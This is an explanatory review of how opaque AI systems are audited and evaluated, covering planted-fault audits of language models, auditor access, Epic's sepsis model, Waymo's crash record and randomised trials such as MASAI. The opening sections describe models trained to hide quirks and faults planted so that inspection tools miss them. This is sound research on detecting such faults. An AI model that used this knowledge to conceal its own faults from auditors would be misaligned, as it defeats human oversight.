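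Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way a fault is planted affects how easily it is found. They used seven training methods to give 61 small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then applied four tools that read or alter the models' internal activity. The training method greatly affected how easily the tools revealed a quirk, and its effect differed across quirks, tools and base models.

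The most realistic of the seven methods mixed the quirk into data from a stage of the base model's original training. It often produced the models that were hardest to read, though models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. These models have only about a billion parameters, but the results suggest that many earlier tests overstated how well the tools work.

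Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reply that researchers should build better test models and check them before use. They also found that carelessly planting a fault can damage the model, which makes the fault harder to find. In one case, two models showed the same quirk 71% of the time, but one repeated itself when answering ordinary questions. A tool that translates internal activity into words picked up the quirk less often in the damaged model. Across 19 models, those with better general knowledge tended to give clearer readings (correlation 0.76).

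Their remedy is to blend the altered weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × altered weights

A smaller *q* brings the model closer to normal but weakens the fault. In a medical model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias stayed at full strength down to *q* = 0.8 and became too weak at 0.6. Wang and colleagues then had a language model audit 163 models, each with one of three medical biases. It found racial bias most often and age bias least. More realistic models weren't consistently easier or harder to audit. The auditor uncovered more in models with racial bias when they had kept more medical knowledge, but less in models with gender bias when they had kept more of their ability to chat.

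Some planted faults are probably harder to find than most natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to conceal their faults, whereas an X-ray network that relies on a metal token was not trained to hide this. In theory, some faults can even be planted so that no efficient inspection can find them.

A success rate on planted faults is therefore a poor estimate of how likely auditors are to find a natural one. It is more useful for rejecting tools, since a tool that misses faults with readable traces is unlikely to do better on subtler ones. Results from older and smaller models may also apply poorly to newer ones. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

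### What auditors can do with different access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the methods auditors can use depend on what developers let them see.

| Access | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only | Answers to inputs they choose | Run test sets, try to provoke failures by hand, reuse attacks developed on other models |
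| Internal | Weights, internal activity, the ability to retrain | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, study internal features, bring out dormant abilities |
| Documentary | Training data, code, design records, the developer's own test results | Trace faults to data or decisions, aim new tests at gaps in old ones |

Internal access helps most directly in the search for inputs that cause failures. With an image model, an auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer, and then alter the picture in the way most likely to cause an error. An auditor who sees only outputs has to estimate those effects from many queries. The calculation is harder for text because a word can't change by a small amount, though researchers have found approximations.

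Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservative and liberal users what each group wants to hear. Test conversations can only show that it didn't do so in those conversations. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups, it has no basis for treating them differently. The argument is sound in principle, but the tools for examining internal activity may miss a real distinction, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect.

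*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least output-only access. Auditors can easily repeat output-only tests, which show how the system itself behaves. The AuditBench results partly support relying on outputs alone. The three best original tools did so, but they needed more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows. The self-reporting method that later outperformed them requires internal access, because auditors have to add weights to the model.

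None of the AuditBench tools gave the investigator the training data. The data would have made the task far easier, because each target had learned from 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents that displayed or described the behaviour. Faults that arise naturally are seldom so obvious in the data, but some can be seen there, such as the split between sources in the COVID-19 dataset.

Developers worry that their models will leak if auditors get wider access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their programs on the developer's computers without copying the weights, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors already do, under confidentiality agreements.

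### Auditing everything around the model

Most of these experiments examine a model by itself, although a hospital or bank uses it as one part of a larger system. An audit of a diagnostic network won't reveal that other software sometimes sends it the wrong patient's scan. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare this with aviation, where auditors separately check how components work together. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after a change to the control software was inadequately reviewed and pilots were poorly prepared for the errors it could cause.

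Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found 58 that dealt with how a system's parts interact with each other or their surroundings. About two thirds of the 58 proposed or discussed an approach without applying an existing one. An earlier survey they cite found that 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. Their search ended in late 2024, so it misses the most recent work.

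The people who might audit a whole system also have different access to it. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note that developers' own teams usually see the internals, while outside researchers and users see only outputs but may encounter failures that never arise in controlled tests. The paper recommends continuing audits after release, with explicit limits on how often a system may break a stated requirement.

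Before an audit can settle whether a system is faulty, people have to agree on what the system is required to do. When ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones, the developer replied that its scores were fair by another measure, because a given score meant the same risk of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about what counted as a fault. In an experiment with a planted fault, the researchers decide this in advance.

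## Records of systems in use

Records of a system in use cover real cases, including kinds of failure that no experimenter thought to plant. But someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and what to compare the system with. Independent researchers have done this in detail for two widely used systems. They found that a hospital warning score from Epic Systems performed much worse than its developer had reported. Their results for the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, largely agree with the developer's own.

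### Epic's sepsis score

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of dying, so an early warning could save lives. Epic, whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model turns data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. The formula is a logistic regression, which is simple enough for people to follow. The model is opaque mainly because Epic treats the formula as proprietary.

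Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on data from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The hospital's staff received an alert when a patient's score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. Of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, 1,709 (67%) never triggered an alert. Alerts went out for 6,971 patients, of whom only about 12% had sepsis. The alerts could have made the most difference for the 183 patients with sepsis (7%) whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly.

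Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to identify sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, which better show when the illness began and so are more useful to a hospital that wants early warnings.

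Hospitals outside Michigan also had low scores. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 922,754 hospitalisations and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Two of the studies overlap, covering the same Michigan hospital in much the same years. The third covers nine hospitals in one network, where AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

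### Predictions made after doctors had acted

Even 0.63 overstates how much a doctor could learn from the model. Doctors often suspect sepsis hours before a patient meets the formal criteria, and they order blood cultures, measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen) or give antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, so a model that uses the record can raise the patient's score because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

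Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this at the same hospital using 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score for each patient up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
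|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it can't measure how well the model warns of it. The middle row is the usual test. But in 85% of sepsis cases, the first relevant order came before the patient met the criteria, and once the team removed predictions made after that order, the model did no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.61 when predictions stopped at the first order for fluids, and 0.53 when they stopped at the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input.

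Not all of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is evidence that the model was copying doctors. An earlier cut-off also leaves less data, and predicting further ahead is harder for any model. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar information, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model 0.09, so more than half of the loss could reflect the harder task. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the size of such a drop doesn't measure how much a model relies on doctors' judgement, because moving the cut-off changes the mix of scores being compared. The 0.47 is still the figure that matters to a hospital that wants the model to find patients its doctors have missed.

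This differs from the X-ray shortcuts because the doctors' orders are in the record when the model makes its prediction, and they do predict sepsis. A model that relies on them would also score well in an external validation at another hospital, since doctors there order blood cultures too. Evaluators would find the fault only by checking what the doctors already knew.

In response to the criticism, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical settings and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. That is possible, because even a redundant alert may prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion. But that benefit would come from the reminder and would not improve the model's measured accuracy. The model did no better in emergency departments. *External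 validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught 14.7% of cases in two of them, with a median warning time of zero.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can refit it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after those systems had installed the new version. To compare the sites, the team set the alert level at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

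| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors acted | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The outside figures match or beat that at three of the four sites and come close at Michigan. Excluding predictions made after doctors acted now lowers the AUROC very little. The old model, scored on the same patients, reached between 0.65 and 0.84. Its best result is slightly above the range Epic originally claimed for it, which shows how much an AUROC depends on the hospital and on the definition of sepsis. This study defined sepsis differently from the earlier Michigan work.

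Most alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is uncommon rather than because the model is poor. Of 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959, which adds about 163 false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports similar results, with an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

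Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total.

The study's results may also be partly circular, because its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and a doctor who responds to an alert may order both. A patient could then count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert that appeared to predict it. However, the rate of sepsis did not rise at any of the four sites after the new version arrived, and all four had already used alerts from the old version.

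In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, the number of crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

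| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The size of the gain depends on the kind of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. For crashes that involved no other road user, 72 were expected and 2 occurred. The gain was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 169 expected and 88 occurring, as a car can do little to stop another vehicle from hitting it from behind.

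The 95% in the top row rests on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, which implies about 58 expected and 3 seen, and with luck the 3 could easily have been 1 or 6. If such crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the true average over this distance is *λ*, the chance of seeing three or fewer is

e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2 + *λ*³/6)

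The chance of seeing three or fewer crashes drops to 2.5% when *λ* is about 8.8, and the chance of seeing three or more drops to 2.5% when *λ* is about 0.62. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is therefore 0.62 to 8.8 crashes. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1% to 15% of that rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. To change the conclusion, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high, since only then would 58 fall to 8.8. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious and leaves a crash's status unknown until it has the report. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

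### Why deaths don't settle it

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from the RAND study, about three people would die over 271.3 million miles of human driving. Even with no deaths, that distance would have fallen just short of the 275 million death-free miles that RAND calculated for 95% confidence.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymos. In January, at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo collided in San Francisco, killing one person. In Arizona, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo and being thrown into the road. A third death, in Dallas, came in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of these deaths.

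With two deaths seen and about three expected, the same calculation puts the true death rate anywhere from 8% to 240% of the human rate. Both deaths should also be among the three serious crashes, because that category includes fatal ones. Human drivers have roughly one death for every 20 crashes of this severity, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes can't be assumed to apply to deaths. The two deaths also don't suggest that the cars are unusually lethal, because other drivers or riders apparently caused them.

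Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because its vehicles have not driven enough miles. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulator reproduces the behaviour of the other people involved.

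### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, whereas people don't report about half of all crashes by human drivers to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, 159 met this test.

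Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance by the same Poisson method, the true reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure for its longer record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives results by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin.

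Austin shows no gain, but Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, and the sample was small. Its later record of 21 million miles in the city shows 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. San Francisco is a more interesting exception because Waymo had driven there much longer. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, so its advantage in the city seems far greater for crashes that hurt people than for crashes in general.

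Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that Waymo's sample is too small. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same places and years, over 4,000 times as many as Waymo. But almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, and whether luck could explain the difference depends on its size and on the number of crashes in that group. Waymo had 64 crashes where about 203 would be expected, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The sample is too small for Austin alone, and it would be too small for deaths.

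Waymo told Claims Journal, in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), that the IIHS study validated the company's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles. That peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), supplied the method for the current figures. The two analyses agree, but both rely on data from Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports that the insurers' researchers read.

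### Who sets the benchmark

Waymo's employees calculate the human crash rate that the taxis are compared with. They take crashes from state police records and mileage from public statistics, and give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. This weighting is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes, but it also lets the company make choices that affect the result. Waymo publishes the data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, and the insurers reached a similar figure for injuries without using Waymo's benchmark.

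Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are easy to compare wrongly, because one crash can involve two vehicles. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then crashes has the same record as either driver, yet it looks twice as dangerous if it is compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts vehicles in crashes for both robotaxis and human drivers.

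NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes among human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark in its table to allow for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction relative to that rate would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction to the serious-injury benchmark.

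In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs raises the objection that the average driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the present situation, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

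Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are newer. But a study by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's participation, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those for recent human-driven models and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

Robotaxis also spend much of their time without passengers, so there is often nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. This explained about 42% of the gap Jang found between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo responds that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes also fell, by 82%. This is a good defense of the overall result, but some of the reduction in injuries must still come from empty seats.

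### Roads, software and harms outside the record

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles to analyse. The taxis also drive on slow streets more than human drivers do. In the insurers' study, half of the Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, have published human crash rates on freeways for use in later comparisons.

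Waymo's driverless taxis have had problems on freeways. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in June after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, California banned the taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. These events don't contradict the taxis' record on city streets, but they show that a system with a good record can fail in conditions the record doesn't cover.

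The 271.3 million miles were also driven by many versions of the software, so the 95% reflects their combined record rather than that of the current version. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers have long pooled data on different makers' versions of features such as automatic braking. It relies on separate tests before each release. Pooling is a fair way to judge the company's general approach, but it could hide a recent decline in safety.

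Some Waymo cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company finished installing a fix across its fleet in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator then opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix was installed.

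Crash statistics don't count a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus unless it hits someone, or one that stops in front of an ambulance, even if a patient dies because of the delay. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when two drivers collide while avoiding it. This is reasonable, since police records also leave out human drivers in the same position. But if robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do, for instance by stopping unexpectedly, the comparison won't show it.

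Robotaxis travel empty between passengers, which adds miles that private cars would not have driven, but this is a smaller concern. Their rate of injury crashes is 82% below the human rate, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### What incident reports leave out

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its fleet was growing quickly, so it is hard to tell from these counts whether its driving got better or worse. Researchers also need to know how many miles the cars drove, but federal rules require companies to report crashes and not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. The insurers' researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, a former rival, but without mileage they could not calculate a crash rate. Waymo is therefore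 the only company whose safety record outsiders can check, and because it chose to disclose its mileage, its results are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

The reports need a lot of cleaning. Jang began with 3,773 filings, which described 2,668 separate incidents on public roads, and kept 2,450. Companies also fill in the form differently. For a car with no driver, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching the 2021–2024 data for "None" would therefore find 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. Towing is a misleading sign of damage, because companies also send tow trucks for cars that have stopped working. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159.

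The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from these descriptions and checked the results against other fields on the form. The form listed a police agency for 512 crashes. The model classified 240 of these as too minor to report to the police, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. In 26 crashes, the position of the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions.

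This matters for the insurers' study because its researchers also relied on the descriptions. Jang notes that police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers had judged too minor to report. Adding all of those back would raise the total from 159 to about 251. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, from 64 to about 101, its crash rate would still be half the human rate. The 68% could therefore be too high, but the direction of the result would not change.

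### Evidence that comes after exposure

Field records can show how accurate a medical system is with real patients or how often a driving system crashes on real streets, but they are much weaker evidence of what a system causes. The new sepsis model typically gives its correct warnings between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors act, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether patients lived longer as a result. Comparing death rates before and after a hospital installs the model wouldn't settle this either, because staffing, treatments and patients change over the same period.

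If a system only gives advice, a hospital can collect some of this evidence safely by calculating the scores without showing them to anyone and checking later which patients developed sepsis. The four health systems did this with the old model after the new one had replaced it. A hospital that had done this before switching on the alerts could have found the 0.63 without sending any false alarms. Instead, the Michigan results appeared three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals already had it.

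A driving system can't be tested fully in this way. Its software can run silently while a person drives, but once it would have braked or turned differently from the driver, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Engineers can put a safety driver behind the wheel, as Waymo did, but the results then reflect both the software and the driver. To find out how the car does alone, someone has to let it drive alone among people who haven't agreed to take part. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, and human drivers would have been in over 1,000. Nobody could have known that figure before the cars had driven those miles. The insurers' study covers driving up to the end of 2024. By the time it appeared in July 2026, the fleet had driven more than 220 million additional miles with newer software.

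## Randomised trials of opaque systems

A hospital can find out what a system causes by using it for some patients, chosen at random, and not for others. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the system and one without, and nobody can observe both. But if chance alone decides who gets the system, two large groups should be alike in everything else that matters, including things nobody thought to record. The average effect is then simple to estimate:

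effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

A randomised trial can estimate a system's effect without anyone knowing how the system works, which is also why doctors can rely on drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. But the estimate covers the combined effect of the software, its instructions and the people who use it, so if patients do better, the trial doesn't show which part helped.

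### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial tested Transpara, a commercial system that looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). Its source code is not public. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

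In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image themselves. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women didn't. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

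*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final result, on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Outcome | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
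| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (called back, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. If the AI made no difference, a gap in detection this large would arise by chance in about two trials in 1,000. The AI group's figures include 368 examinations for which the AI system, Transpara, produced no score, because the researchers analysed women in the group they had been assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. Dropping those examinations would have made the groups less alike.

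Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because their number should rise if AI causes radiologists to miss dangerous tumours. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, and an increase of about three per 10,000 women remains possible.

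### What happened to the other 65 cancers

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, so about 65 more women were diagnosed. Some of that difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women by exposing them to unnecessary treatment.

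The types of tumour found are somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues stress that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that there was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that often stays harmless. But of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I cancers, which usually grow slowly. Sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity, so the increase can't show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

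The MASAI trial could detect a rise in false alarms or a large rise in missed cancers, and found neither. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

### Accurate warnings that changed nothing

In a trial at a children's hospital in Nashville, using an accurate model did not reduce the harm it predicted. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with an AUROC of 0.80 that recalculates each child's risk of a blood clot every day. When a child in the intervention group reached a risk of 2.5%, a blood specialist was to check the record and, if a preventive drug seemed safe, advise the child's doctors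 to start one. There were 77 clots in 8,717 hospital stays with this service and 58 in 8,710 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

The model had flagged 71 of the 77 clots. The trouble came afterwards:

- It flagged 974 stays in the intervention group, but the specialists didn't work at weekends or on holidays and reviewed only 490.
- They judged the drug unsuitable in 203 of those and recommended it in the other 287.
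- The children's doctors followed the recommendation in 74 stays (26%), often declining because the child was about to go home or another specialist had objected.

Of the 71 clots in flagged stays, 55 occurred where the specialists had made no recommendation, so better compliance could have prevented at most the other 16.

The same data show why random assignment matters. Clots occurred in 9.5% of the stays where doctors followed the advice and in 4.2% of those where they didn't. The drug need not have caused this difference, because doctors chose whom to treat, and the children they treated had higher predicted risks. After adjusting for this, Walker and colleagues found no significant difference between either set of children and high-risk children in the control group.

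Hospitals can also lack the capacity to act on a correct warning. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The tool had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. The software cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. The median wait for a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis, was 53 days with or without it. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

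In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study, Woznitza said the bottleneck was everything after the report, such as booking the scan and finding a clinic slot. An earlier study by members of the same team supports this. When staff read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Radiologists had the software on all days of the later trial, so its result is about the queue, not whether AI helps them spot cancer.

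AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported that, in an early analysis of 2,750 imaging studies, the wait for CT was 27 days with the software and 32 days without it. The final analysis, of 13,347 scans, found no such advantage.

### Doctors with a language model

Sánchez's search, last updated in August 2026, found only one randomised trial of AI help with open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to work out what is wrong from a patient's whole story. The doctors worked on written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

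GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably do better alone. Better models wouldn't necessarily help the doctors, who gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4 even though it was much more accurate than they were. They may have asked it too little or rejected good answers. Trusting it more would also be risky. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model misled even doctors with training in AI.

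Users can also be right to set the system's advice aside. The MASAI radiologists had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 39% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit this freedom to overrule the system with keeping false positives low. The joint performance of a system and its users has to be measured, because neither one's accuracy alone predicts it.

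### Harms too rare to see

The number of patients a trial needs rises steeply as the outcome becomes rarer or the effect smaller. For an uncommon outcome with probability *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in the other, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Walker and colleagues planned to detect a 40% fall in clots, from 10 per 1,000 children to 5.95. Even for a reduction this large, the formula gives about 7,600 children per group, close to the 7,500 they planned.

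An effect on deaths is much harder to detect. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 women die of breast cancer during a trial's follow-up, and that a new way of screening lowers this to 1.8. Researchers would need about 745,000 women per group to detect the difference, 14 times as many as MASAI had.

A kind of harm that never happens without the system would be easier to notice, because one case might be enough. But if no such case occurred among the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group, the 3/*p* rule means researchers could be 95% confident only that the rate was below one in 17,700. A programme that screens a million women a year could still have more than 50 cases annually.

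### A new version before the result

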